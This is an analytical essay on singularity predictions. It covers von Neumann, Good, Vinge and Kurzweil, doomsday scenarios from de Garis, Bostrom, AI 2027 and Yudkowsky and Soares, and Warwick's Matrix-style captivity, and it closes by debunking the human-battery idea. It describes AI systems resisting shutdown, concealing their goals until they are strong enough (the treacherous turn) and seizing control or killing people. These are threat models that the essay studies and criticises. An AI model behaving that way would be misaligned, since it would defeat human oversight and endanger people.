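# Doomsday and Matrix-style predictions about the technological singularity, and the philosophical assumptions behind them

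## What the singularity means

The technological singularity is a predicted point at which machines, or humans enhanced by technology, surpass human intelligence and the future can no longer be foreseen in familiar terms. Mathematicians, inventors and science-fiction writers have predicted it since the mid-twentieth century. Some of them look forward to it, while others expect machines more intelligent than people to kill humanity, take permanent control of the world, or keep people alive as captives, perhaps in a computer-generated world like the one in the film *The Matrix* (1999). These predictions rest on assumptions about what minds are, what intelligence does and what makes a life real. Philosophers were arguing about most of those questions long before computers existed.

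The word "singularity" has changed meaning several times, and much of the disagreement about the singularity is between people who use the word to mean different things.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The first person known to have spoken of a singularity in technological progress is the Hungarian-American mathematician John von Neumann. The evidence is a single sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957* (Ulam, 1958), a memorial essay by a friend and fellow mathematician. Ulam recalled a conversation about accelerating technology and changes in how people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in their known form. The sentence is Ulam's paraphrase, and it gives no date and doesn't mention machines more intelligent than people. It comes straight after a description of von Neumann's worry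 that humanity might one day lose interest in science, so the conversation may have been about the fate of a civilisation as much as the power of its machines.

In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician Irving John Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, he expected such a machine to design better ones, leading to an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century.

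Good's paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early, so it is hardly a prophecy of doom. Based on an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, Good valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much. He conceded that the value might be negative, because the human race might become redundant. He also called the machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

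Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, used the word "singularity" in a magazine article in 1983 and presented the version of the idea most people now know at a NASA-sponsored symposium ten years later. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He wrote that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based the date on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he used a comparison with evolution to explain why the change would be so drastic. Natural selection can only test things in the world, whereas humans can imagine possibilities and solve many problems thousands of times faster. He argued that minds that could do the same at much higher speeds would differ from humans as radically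 as humans differ from other animals.

Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity, and he noted that von Neumann seemed to have had only ordinary progress in mind. He also thought Good had left out the most disturbing consequence, which was that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. The modern definition's claim that the future after the singularity is unforeseeable comes partly from Vinge's work as a science-fiction writer. He reported that science-fiction writers who extrapolated carefully kept running into "an opaque wall across the future".

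The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to a mass readership and changed it. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) describes a period in which technological change is so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He attributes this to what he calls the law of accelerating returns, the claim that evolution inherently speeds up and that technology continues biological evolution by other means, rather than to any single invention. He compares the process to lily pads that double every few days, covering less than one per cent of a lake seven doublings before they fill it. Kurzweil held that the rate of innovation doubles every decade, and calculated that the twenty-first century would bring twenty thousand years of progress at the pace of the year 2000. As change accelerated, he expected people to merge with their technology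 until no distinction between human and machine remained. His date was 2045, according to the headline of a contemporary Los Angeles Times review, *Futurist Sees Machines, Humans Merging in 2045*. *The Prophet*, The New Republic's review of his later book *The Singularity Is Nearer*, reports that he has kept to that date.

Kurzweil quotes both von Neumann and Good but slightly misrepresents each. He reads von Neumann as describing exponential growth, though Ulam, who reported von Neumann's remark, wrote only of accelerating progress. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Kurzweil puts a full stop before that condition, which Vinge had quoted in full. Nearly everything doomsday writers say concerns the possibility that the condition won't be met.

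### Acceleration, discontinuity, superintelligence

Amnon Eden, a computer scientist who co-edited a collection of essays for and against the singularity, proposes in *The Singularity Controversy* (2016) that every serious account of a singularity by the middle of this century combines acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence.

Acceleration means that some quantity grows at an increasing rate. The quantity is intelligence in Good, computing power for a given sum of money in Kurzweil, and economic output or the flow of energy in other writers. Discontinuity means a turning point in history past which earlier experience is no guide. Eden compares it to the event horizon of a black hole. Light cannot escape from behind the horizon, so an outside observer cannot see what happens there. Nothing in these predictions has to become infinite, although the mathematical term "singularity" suggests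 it. Kurzweil's mathematical example is the function 1/x, which exceeds every finite limit as x approaches zero. Superintelligence means that a system far outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Eden adds that IQ scores would be meaningless for such a system.

The formula sorts the literature well, though it fits some accounts loosely. Von Neumann's remark includes acceleration and discontinuity but not superintelligence. Kurzweil insists that growth rates stay finite and the curve never breaks, and that the rupture exists only from the standpoint of people who have not enhanced themselves. Eden discusses the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and superintelligence but denies the discontinuity because he thinks the transition would matter no more, on a cosmic scale, than earlier rises in complexity.

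Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in 2007 that the leading definitions contradict one another. Kurzweil extends his curves past the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, the point where Vinge says that the models fail. Yudkowsky's argument seems right, and it creates a difficulty for doomsday predictions, because anyone who holds that nothing after the singularity is foreseeable cannot consistently predict extermination. A doomsday prediction therefore has to assume a milder discontinuity, in which the details are unforeseeable but some general conclusions about powerful machines still hold.

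Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012), both then at Yudkowsky's institute, use "intelligence explosion" and "technological singularity" for the same chain of events, in which human-level AI leads fairly quickly to systems far more capable than all of humanity. It is clearer to reserve "intelligence explosion" for one mechanism, the rapid growth in machine intelligence that comes from machines designing better machines, because a singularity might arrive some other way.

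### Machines or enhanced humans

Vinge listed several ways that superhuman intelligence might arise. Computers might become superhumanly intelligent, or large networks might do so together with their users. The link between people and computers might become so close that the users could be considered superhumanly intelligent, or biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect directly. Vinge called the approach through networks and interfaces "intelligence amplification" and suspected that it was much the easier route, since the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans.

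Eden distinguishes two singularities. In the artificial-intelligence version, machines overtake humanity, and the writers who describe it usually fear it. In the human-enhancement version, people become superintelligent, and the writers who describe it usually hope for an end to disease, ageing and hunger. Eden blames much of the confusion in public debate on journalists who mix the two. If one person says the singularity may be the worst event in history and another says it will cure ageing, they probably have different events in mind.

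Kurzweil belongs mostly with the enhancers. He calls his singularity neither utopian nor dystopian and grants that it will also strengthen destructive inclinations, but his tone is favorable. In his summary of *The Singularity Is Near*, he even lists virtual reality that engages all the senses, "like 'The Matrix'", among the benefits. Objections to the artificial-intelligence version of the singularity may not apply to the enhancement version, because people might still improve their own brains even if no machine could ever think.

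### Intelligence and experience

All the definitions above define superintelligence by performance. Good's refers to what the machine can do, and Muehlhauser and Salamon's refers to its capabilities. Neither requires the machine to feel or experience anything, so a superintelligence in this sense may or may not be conscious. Good plainly saw the difference between performance and experience, because he listed whether a machine could feel pain among the separate ethical problems that his invention would raise.

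Vinge is less careful here. His first route to the singularity is the development of computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. He allows that certain philosophical arguments against machine minds may be sound, in which case the hardware would become very powerful but nothing would ever "wake up" and no runaway would follow. That inference assumes that only a machine that is awake could outdo people at designing machines, which Good's definition does not require.

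In the philosophy of mind, *computationalism* is the view that having a mind consists in carrying out the right computation, so a brain has a mind because of how it processes information. The philosopher John Searle gave the name "strong AI" to the version on which running the right program is enough to have a mind.

*Substrate independence* is the claim that a mind could exist in any material that carries out the right processes, including silicon. Computationalists generally accept it, since very different materials can carry out the same computation. Vinge reports that participants at a 1992 workshop on building thinking machines generally agreed with the claim, though he admits that such a workshop was unlikely to attract many opponents.

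*Phenomenal consciousness* is subjective experience. A system has it if there is something it is like to be that system, however intelligent the system is. A person with a toothache has it, and a thermostat presumably doesn't.

### Extermination and captivity

The dark predictions are of two kinds. A *doomsday prediction* holds that superintelligent machines will kill humanity or permanently take control from it. A *Matrix-style prediction* holds that humans will survive as captives of machines, or will live in a computer-generated world. Vinge considered both kinds of fate in 1993. He named physical extinction as one possibility, added that it might not be the scariest, and asked readers to think of the various ways in which people treat animals.

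Doomsday and Matrix-style predictions need different assumptions. A machine capable of killing everyone could do so without having any experiences. Matrix-style predictions involve the experiences of the victims. In some, a person keeps a living brain and a computer supplies the sensory input. In others, the person is part of the computation and has no biological brain, which is possible only if substrate independence is true.

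Doomsday predictions about the singularity are different from the "doomsday argument" of Brandon Carter and John Leslie, which does not involve machines and uses a person's place in the order of all human births to estimate how long the species is likely to last.

### The position in October 2026

The machine Good predicted did not appear by his date. Vinge's predicted period runs until 2030, and Kurzweil's year is still almost two decades away. However, several people close to the AI industry now say the singularity has begun. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said "we are now in the singularity", and Elon Musk, who runs the rival company SpaceXAI, also claimed that it had arrived. In August Patrick and John Collison, founders of the payments company Stripe, said it began on January 1. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund in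 October that it had begun during 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more guarded and said humanity was in the "foothills".

Most of these speakers build or sell the technology they describe, which is a reason for caution, though they also see more of it than outsiders do. It is harder to tell what they mean by "singularity". Altman described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. Much like Kurzweil, he kept Eden's acceleration but dropped the sharp break. Being somewhere on a steep curve does not by itself show that anyone has built the machine Good defined.

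## Predictions that superintelligent machines will end humanity

In 1993, Vinge named physical extinction as one possible result of the singularity but said little about how it would happen. Later writers proposed mechanisms, and some added dates or probabilities, but they disagree even about who would kill humanity.

### Wars, replicators and competition

At a laboratory in Brussels, Hugo de Garis was trying to build what he called the world's first artificial brain while warning the public that work like his would probably lead to billions of deaths. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?*, de Garis (2001) expected this century's machines to become "artilects" (artificial intellects), so far beyond human intelligence that he called them godlike.

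De Garis based his estimate of the machines' powers on hardware. In *The Artilect War*, a later paper, he calculated that the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons with some 10⁴ connections each, and that each connection carries at most about 10 bits a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits a second. A hand-held device that stored one bit on every atom could process 10⁴⁰ bits a second, and one the size of an asteroid could process 10⁵². He granted that speed and size alone do not amount to intelligence, but he expected brain science to supply what was missing.

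De Garis predicted that the question of whether to build such machines would dominate world politics. "Cosmists" would want to build them, almost as a religious duty. "Terrans" would want to prevent it, because artilects might one day exterminate humanity. A third group, the "Cyborgs", would want to become artilects by adding components to their own brains, and the Terrans would count them as enemies too. Since nobody could defeat artilects once they existed, the Terrans would strike first rather than wait for proof of the danger. They would seize the world government that de Garis expected by mid-century and kill Cosmists and Cyborgs by the million. The Cosmists, anticipating this, would already have armed themselves. To estimate the death toll, de Garis extrapolated from earlier wars, which killed about 1 million people in the Napoleonic wars, 20 million in the First World War and 50 to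 100 million in the Second. The trend reaches billions late in the twenty-first century.

In this prediction people kill one another, and they may do so before any artilect exists. De Garis saw "no way out" of the war, but he treated extermination by artilects only as a risk. They might come to see humans as pests, or they might leave the planet and ignore them. He counted himself in both camps. He thought that never building an artilect would be a greater tragedy than losing the human species, and yet he wanted people to have the chance to stop the work in time. When he asked his lecture audiences to vote on whether to build artilects, they usually split somewhere between 60/40 and 40/60. (The British roboticist Kevin Warwick had already predicted in 1997 that machines would rule over people, but as captors more than as killers.)

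Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, became worried after a conversation with Kurzweil in 1998. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) grouped robotics with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because the products of all three might copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which explodes only once, a self-copying machine can multiply beyond anyone's control. One of his worst cases is "gray goo", in which tiny replicators, too tough and fast-spreading to stop, destroy the living world. Gray goo needs no intelligence, so that part of Joy's warning is unrelated to the singularity.

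His warning about robots drew on two other writers. One of them, the roboticist Hans Moravec, compared humanity's prospects with those of South America's marsupials, which almost all died out within a few thousand years of the arrival of slightly more efficient mammals from the north. Moravec argued that in a completely free market, robotic industries would compete for matter, energy and space, driving prices so high that people could no longer afford to live. He thought governments could delay this, perhaps for a long time, by taxing the robots' output to support people.

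The other writer was Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber, whom Kurzweil had quoted in a book. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous but saw some merit in the passage. It describes a society that lets machines make more and more of its decisions because they decide better than people do. The machines gain power without seizing it or being handed it. Eventually the decisions become too complex for people to make, and switching the machines off would amount to suicide. Kaczynski also considered the case in which a small elite keeps control of the machines. The elite would no longer need other people's labour and might exterminate them or keep them like domestic animals.

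Joy thought that an intelligent robot might be possible by 2030, when he expected computers to be a million times as powerful as the personal computers of 2000. He gave no probability of his own for human extinction, but he cited the philosopher John Leslie, who put the risk from any cause at 30 per cent or more, and Kurzweil, who gave humanity a "better than even chance" of coming through. Joy believed that people could still avoid extinction by giving up the most dangerous research, and his model was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons.

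### From contempt to indifference

The physicist Stephen Hawking gave the best-known short version of the prediction in December 2014. In the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*, he said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". He was answering a question about his new speech system, which used a basic form of AI. He thought such primitive forms very useful, but he feared a machine that matched or surpassed people. It would redesign itself at an ever-increasing rate, he argued, and humans, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. His argument takes Good's idea of an intelligence explosion and adds that humans could lose out. Hawking gave no date or probability, and he didn't explain why a machine that had overtaken people would also get rid of them.

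In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that a machine could end humanity without hating anyone. According to his *orthogonality thesis*, almost any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal, so a machine would not become kind by becoming clever. According to *instrumental convergence*, agents with very different final goals would pursue similar means, such as survival and resources. Bostrom's most famous example is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. It would have a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't make paperclips while it is off. It would also have a reason to take the matter and energy that people need to live, and even the atoms in their bodies.

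Bostrom also explained why people might fail to intervene. The machine would have reason to behave well while it was weak, and would turn on people only once it was strong enough to win. He called this the "treacherous turn". If the machine then improved quickly, it might gain a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead big enough to take control of the world. He presented catastrophe as a plausible default outcome, not a certainty, and much of the book is about ways to prevent it.

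The imagined cause of doom had changed by then. De Garis's artilects might kill people because they look down on them, while Bostrom's paperclip maker would kill them because they are in the way or made of something useful. But the older predictions already contained some of the later ideas. Moravec's robots ruin humanity incidentally, while competing with one another. De Garis expected engineers to evolve artilects instead of designing them piece by piece, which he thought would make their behaviour too complex to predict. Later writers gave that unpredictability a much larger role, because developers now train AI systems on data rather than writing their behaviour line by line.

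### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea of an indifferent machine into a story with dates. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist and blogger. In their scenario, a fictional American company uses AI systems to speed up AI research until the systems do nearly all of it. The company then finds evidence that its most advanced system has unintended goals, and the story splits into two endings. In the "slowdown" ending, the company pulls back and people remain in charge. In the "race" ending, it carries on because a Chinese rival is close behind.

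The race ending seems to go well for several years. The AI waits until people believe they have solved the problem of giving it the right goals. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, and the stock market soars. The American and Chinese systems then jointly produce a successor called Consensus-1, supposedly to keep the peace between the two countries. *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, a sceptical essay by the psychologist Steven Pinker (2026), quotes the next part. Consensus-1 spends about three months building factories and solar panels around human settlements, covering prairies and icecaps, until it finds the remaining people "too much of an impediment". In mid-2030 it releases a dozen biological weapons in major cities. These quietly infect almost everyone, and a chemical spray then triggers them. Most people die within hours, and drones hunt down the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

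Consensus-1 leaves people alive as long as they hinder it little, and kills them when they take up room it could use. It has no grievance against them. The scenario also includes Bostrom's treacherous turn, which unfolds over years of apparent success.

The "2027" in the title is the year the story's machines become superhuman, and the killing comes three years later. In a footnote, Kokotajlo, Lifland and their co-authors explain that the story shows roughly their *mode*, the single most likely date, for the arrival of AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly a machine that matches people in every area). Their *medians*, the dates by which they thought AGI as likely as not to have arrived, were somewhat later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an episode of a podcast about AI safety research, Lifland added that the timeline had been close to Kokotajlo's median when they began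 writing. He also said they wanted the story to be as plausible as its level of detail allowed, though a more specific story is less likely to come true exactly as told.

The race ending is therefore not a forecast that drones will be hunting people in 2030. According to Pinker, Alexander's own estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity has ranged from one in five to one in three, without a specified date.

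### Near-certainty and ten per cent

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, are far more confident. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they predict that sufficiently intelligent AIs will develop goals of their own, that these goals will bring them into conflict with people, and that people would lose by a wide margin. Their prediction applies if someone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding like today's, and they want governments to make sure that nobody does. Their website for the book says it is "not too late to change course".

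These predictions set no date. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) states that the "one easy call" about the future of AI is that people who build superhuman AI will, by default, lose control of it. The book includes a story of how extinction might happen, but presents it as only one possibility. Similarly, someone playing chess against a world champion can be fairly sure of losing without knowing which moves will beat him. A doomsday prediction needs only this milder kind of discontinuity, in which the outcome is fairly predictable even though the steps leading to it are not.

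In *Book Review*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, Alexander contrasted the book's bluntness with the moderate tone of people who share its worry but want to stay on good terms with universities, companies and governments. He thought both groups were sincere. His own estimate of a third or less shows how widely people who count as prophets of doom can disagree.

The predictions reached a much larger audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic. In posts quoted by International Business Times in *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us*, he wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of racing towards a superintelligence that improves itself, and predicted systems that could hack anything and acquire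 real power and resources. He told CNN that existing models posed no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people at that level. He told the Wall Street Journal that things could already be out of control by the end of 2027, a prediction about losing control rather than extinction.

Evan Hubinger, who leads research at Anthropic on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. He put the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He added that current models were not an extinction threat, and that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Financial Express pointed out in *AI could kill all humans* that the estimate was his own and not the company's. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, also wrote in support of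 Coxon, and he too said he was not speaking for the company, according to LBC's *They're gambling with our lives* (2026).

Coxon and Hubinger claimed different things, though news reports often ran their statements together. Coxon described what other people believe is possible before about 2030 and gave no number. Hubinger gave a number, but for a decade ending in 2036. Both attached conditions. Coxon asked for coordination between companies and perhaps a temporary ban on making models more capable. He told Axios, as reported in Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to win would do later. He also said he had left before any of his Anthropic shares vested and so had nothing to gain from talking up the company's value.

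Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, called Hubinger's figure "not unreasonable" on British television. The science writer Philip Ball, who reports the remark, is less convinced. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he observes that none of these warnings is new and complains that journalists hardly asked where they came from.

### The shared argument

Most of these predictions are versions of one argument, though hardly anyone states all of it. In full it has five premises.

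1. Machines can match human intelligence.
2. Once they do, they will improve very fast.
3. They will act on goals of their own.
4. Those goals will lead them to displace or kill humans.
5. Humans will be unable to stop them.

It follows that if people build human-level machines, humanity will die or permanently lose control of its future.

"Match" in premise 1 refers to performance, as in Good's definition. The improvement in premise 2 can have any cause, such as an intelligence explosion or steady work by human engineers. "Goals of their own" in premise 3 means goals other than those the makers intended, such as a goal that emerged by accident in training or one the makers stated badly. Premise 4 covers both hostility and indifference. Premise 5 covers a machine that defeats people in a conflict, one that deceives them until it is too late, and one they can no longer live without.

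The conclusion also depends on people building the machines, and many of the writers hope that they won't. Joy, Yudkowsky and Soares accept most of the premises and ask people not to build them. De Garis thought that economic and military pressure would probably make building artilects inevitable, and Coxon fears that competition between companies will have a similar effect.

Someone can take the argument seriously without being close to certain of its conclusion. Suppose a person gives each of the five premises a 63 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance that all five are true is then 0.63⁵, or about 10 per cent. A figure like Hubinger's is therefore compatible with thinking every step more likely than not, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares need to be nearly sure of every step they use.

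The table shows which premises each prediction relies on. "Implied" means the prediction needs the premise, but its author did not make it explicit in the statements described here.

| Prediction | 1. Human-level machines | 2. Fast improvement | 3. Own goals | 4. Displace or kill | 5. Unstoppable | Needs an intelligence explosion? | Needs conscious machines? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| de Garis: war between humans | Expected by both sides | No | No | No | No | No | No |
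| de Garis: artilects exterminate humans | Yes | Yes | Yes | As a risk | Yes | No | No |
| Moravec's competition, in Joy | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Kaczynski's dependence, in Joy | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| Hawking | Yes | Yes | Implied | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Bostrom | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | In his main scenario | No |
| Kokotajlo and colleagues: race ending | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
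| Yudkowsky and Soares | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Coxon | Yes | Yes | Implied | Implied | Yes | Yes | No |
| Hubinger | Implied | Not stated | Implied | Implied | Implied | Not stated | No |

An objection to the intelligence explosion therefore most weakens the predictions of Hawking, Coxon and *AI 2027*. It weakens Yudkowsky and Soares's claim less, because that claim is about what a superintelligence would do, however long it took to build. De Garis expected very rapid improvement, but from human engineers and better hardware. Both mechanisms in Joy's article, a market squeezing people out and a society becoming dependent on its machines, can take generations.

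Kaczynski's scenario departs furthest from the shared argument. It doesn't require machines to have any goals beyond the ones people gave them, and people lose control because they keep choosing the machines' decisions over their own, which are worse. De Garis's war also departs from the argument, because it requires only that enough people believe the rest of it and are willing to kill over it.

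None of the predictions requires a machine to feel anything. This is easy to overlook, as the hotel bar conversation that set Joy worrying shows. Kurzweil said that people would become robots or merge with them, and Searle answered that this couldn't happen because the robots couldn't be conscious. If Searle was right, he had a serious objection to Kurzweil's hope of living on as a machine, but a robot with no inner life could still outbid people for land and energy. Consciousness matters to the shared argument only if a machine cannot have goals without it, in which case premise 3 would be the first one in doubt.

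## Predictions that machines will keep humans captive in a simulated world

*The Matrix* (1999), a film by the Wachowskis, is about a computer hacker called Neo who discovers that the city he lives in is a computer program. In the world outside, intelligent machines have won a war against humans, who blocked out the sun to deprive them of power. The machines now grow humans in pods and draw energy from their bodies, while a computer feeds a shared imaginary world, the Matrix, directly into their brains. A few rebels live outside it, poorly fed and in constant danger. One of them, Morpheus, frees Neo. Another, Cypher, betrays his friends in return for a comfortable life inside the Matrix, with no memory of the bargain.

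*The Matrix* combines four claims: machines rule the world, they keep humans alive for some use, the humans live in a simulation, and the humans don't know it. Some of these can be true without the others. Machines could rule over people who work in fields and factories, without any simulation. Cypher, a character in the film, knows that the steak he eats in the simulation isn't real. Someone who spends an evening in a perfect virtual world of her own choosing is in a simulation but isn't a captive. Most people who have predicted a future like the film's have predicted only part of it.

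### Warwick's human farms

Two years before *The Matrix*, Kevin Warwick predicted that machines would rule and hold humans captive, though not in a simulation. Warwick was professor of cybernetics (the study of communication and control in people and machines) at the University of Reading, and his book *March of the Machines* came out on 6 March 1997. The next day, in a newspaper for academics, Warwick (1997) argued in *Come in humans, your time is up* that humans dominate other animals because they are more intelligent, not because they are stronger or faster, and so will lose that position to anything more intelligent than they are.

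Warwick wasn't worried about a biological rival. If a child were born with a thousand times the normal brain power, he thought, people could drop it in the Thames one night and sleep soundly. A network of machines would be harder to get rid of because its intelligence is spread over a wide area. If it had no physical means of acting, it could take over only banking, trade and the stock exchange. But Warwick imagined a defence network that could launch missiles without a human decision, and thought it might choose to fire before the enemy did, especially if the enemy had a similar system. Neither side could then safely switch its machines off. Once machines reached roughly human intelligence, he wrote, people must be ready for "a life of slavery, with human farms and maybe even human pets".

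The article doesn't explain what the farms would produce. Warwick was presumably thinking of how people treat animals, as Vinge had been four years earlier. But farmers keep cows for milk and meat, so the comparison works only if people have something that machines want.

### From warning to invitation

After the film came out, Warwick treated the future it depicts as a real possibility. In a 1999 Salon interview, *Professor cyborg*, he predicted that computers would match the power of human brains in 20 to 30 years. He considered implants the best defence, since people might keep up with machine intelligence by connecting their brains to it, in what he called "a race against time".

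Kevin Warwick began by experimenting on himself in August 1998, when he had a glass capsule containing a transmitter implanted under the skin of his arm. For nine days, a computer responded to the transmitter by opening doors, turning on lights and greeting him at his office. He told Salon that he soon felt strangely close to the computer, and that linking a brain to a machine would change a person's values and judgement.

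Warwick's verdict on the Matrix changed. In the *Introduction* to a set of philosophical essays on the official Matrix website, the editor, Chris Grau, summarises Warwick's contribution as concluding that a real-life Matrix "need not be feared" if people prepare for it by becoming part machine. This summary is milder than the essay, *The Matrix – Our Future?*, which Warwick wrote no earlier than 2002.

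In the essay, Warwick still expects robots to overtake people and thinks some kind of war is inevitable. The humans would attack the robots' energy supply, perhaps by blocking out the sun. The robots might respond by enslaving them, as Warwick had suggested in a 1998 book, but he now finds it a "much sweeter solution" for them to use humans as batteries. Unlike slaves, who would always resist, captives with a port in the brain and a pleasant dream world to live in would have no reason to. His earlier article described only farms, so this reason for the simulation is new.

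He then recommends it, asking why anyone would want the tough and dangerous life of an individual human when they could belong to the Matrix. He thinks the machines are more morally responsible towards people than people are towards themselves, and he calls for a clampdown on "the party-pooper Neos of this world".

Several things in the essay explain the change. Warwick had enjoyed his implant and thought the benefits outweighed the loss of privacy. He also denies that there is any absolute reality. In his view, each brain reaches its own conclusions from its input, so a brain that gets its input from a computer isn't missing the truth. And he thinks nothing matters except how a life feels from the inside. He disagrees completely with the philosopher Robert Nozick, who had asked whether people would plug themselves in for life to a machine that gave them any experiences they wanted. Nozick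 argued that they have reasons not to, because they want to do things and not merely feel as if they were doing them.

Warwick cites experiments in which rats and chimpanzees could press one button to stimulate the pleasure centres of their own brains and another to get food. They kept pressing the pleasure button, even to the point of starvation, and he adds that they were quite happy about that. This is odd support for life in the Matrix, because the experiments suggest that direct stimulation can override an animal's interest in staying alive. A person in that condition would depend entirely on whoever supplied the food.

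Warwick also calls anyone whose brain is connected to a network a cyborg, and urges people to become cyborgs so that they can share in the machines' future. By that definition, everyone in the film's pods is already a cyborg, yet the machines still use them as batteries. The rebels are better off only because they can unplug themselves, and Warwick gives no reason why machines that had just won a war would let people control their own connections. Some years later, in Scientific American's *Self-Experimenters*, he predicted that people who refused implants would become a subspecies, like cows today. In the essay, by contrast, the people kept in pods are the connected ones.

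### Virtual reality without captors

In a 2003 essay about *The Matrix*, Kurzweil expected the simulation to be the part of the film that came true. He thought that around 2029, robots small enough to travel through the brain's blood vessels would replace the signals from a person's senses with signals from a virtual world. People would enter it because they liked it. He denied that a conflict with malevolent machines was inevitable, arguing that machine thinking would derive from human thinking.

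That is a fair reply to anyone who imagines the machines as wholly alien, and it is somewhat stronger now that AI systems learn from enormous amounts of human writing. But machines could inherit much of human thinking and still treat the creatures in their power badly, as human slaveholders did and the owners of factory farms do.

Both men's predictions require a way to feed a whole simulated world into a brain. In 2002 Warwick had electrodes implanted in the nerves of his left forearm. When he closed his fist in New York, a robot hand in Reading closed too. His wife Irena had a similar implant, and Scientific American reports that he received one pulse when she moved her hand once and three pulses when she moved it three times. In his essay for the official Matrix website, he described feeding a storyline into the brain as the only technical problem left, and promised a brain port "within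 a decade at most". That problem is very large, because a pulse signals that something has happened, but the taste and smell of Cypher's steak, and the restaurant around him, would take a vast number of signals, each delivered to the right place.

Most of the progress since then has been in the other direction, from the brain to the computer. In 2006 a team at Brown University reported that a paralysed man had moved a cursor with a brain implant. As of 2026, implants can also turn some patients' attempted speech into text, but researchers can still send only crude sensations into a brain. Virtual-reality headsets work through the eyes and ears, and the wearer can take them off. Nobody has built Kurzweil's nanobots, and his deadline is three years away. Warwick's decade ended long ago. The delay is stronger evidence against the dates than against the idea, since neither man claimed that people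 would have to solve the problem without help from more intelligent machines.

### The human battery

In a speech transcribed in Library of Social Science's *The Matrix (1999)*, Morpheus explains why the machines keep people. By his account, one person outdoes a 120-volt battery in bioelectricity and also gives off more than 25,000 BTUs of heat. Neither figure is much use. A voltage isn't an amount of energy, and the figure for heat comes without a period of time. (A BTU, or British thermal unit, is about 1,055 joules, so 25,000 of them is roughly what a person gives off in three days.)

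The real output is easy to work out. Someone who eats 2,000 kilocalories a day and lies still in a pod, neither gaining nor losing weight, gives off practically all of that energy as heat:

2,000 × 4,184 joules ÷ 86,400 seconds ≈ 97 watts

This is about as much as an old-fashioned light bulb uses. But machines that run on electricity can't use lukewarm heat directly. They need an engine to convert it, and the laws of thermodynamics limit what any engine can do. The maximum share of the heat that it can turn into work, known as the Carnot limit, depends on the difference between the temperature of the source and that of the surroundings, both measured in kelvins (K). For a body at 310 K (37°C) in a room at 293 K (20°C) it is

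(310 − 293) ÷ 310 ≈ 5.5 per cent

A perfect engine would therefore get about 5 watts out of each person.

Starner (1996) did the same calculation because he wanted to run wearable computers on their users' bodies instead of batteries. He estimated that the 116 watts given off by a seated person could yield 3.7 to 6.4 watts of power, depending on the warmth of the room. About a quarter of the body's heat escapes through evaporation, and excluding it reduced the estimate to 2.8 to 4.8 watts. Real devices recover much less. According to Starner and Paradiso, in *Human Generated Power for Mobile Electronics*, the standard thermoelectric generators of the early 2000s converted only 0.2 to 0.8 per cent of the heat at such small temperature differences. At that rate, a person in a pod would supply less than one watt.

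The film's sunless Earth would presumably be colder than a living room. With surroundings at freezing point, the limit rises only to 12 per cent and the yield to nearly 12 watts, but the captives would need more food or insulation to stay alive.

Better engines wouldn't make the scheme work, because people only convert the energy in their food. A power station that turned 40 per cent of its fuel's heat into electricity would get about 39 watts per captive by burning that food, and it wouldn't need pods, ports or a simulated city. Even an impossible engine that captured all the captives' body heat would only return the energy in the food.

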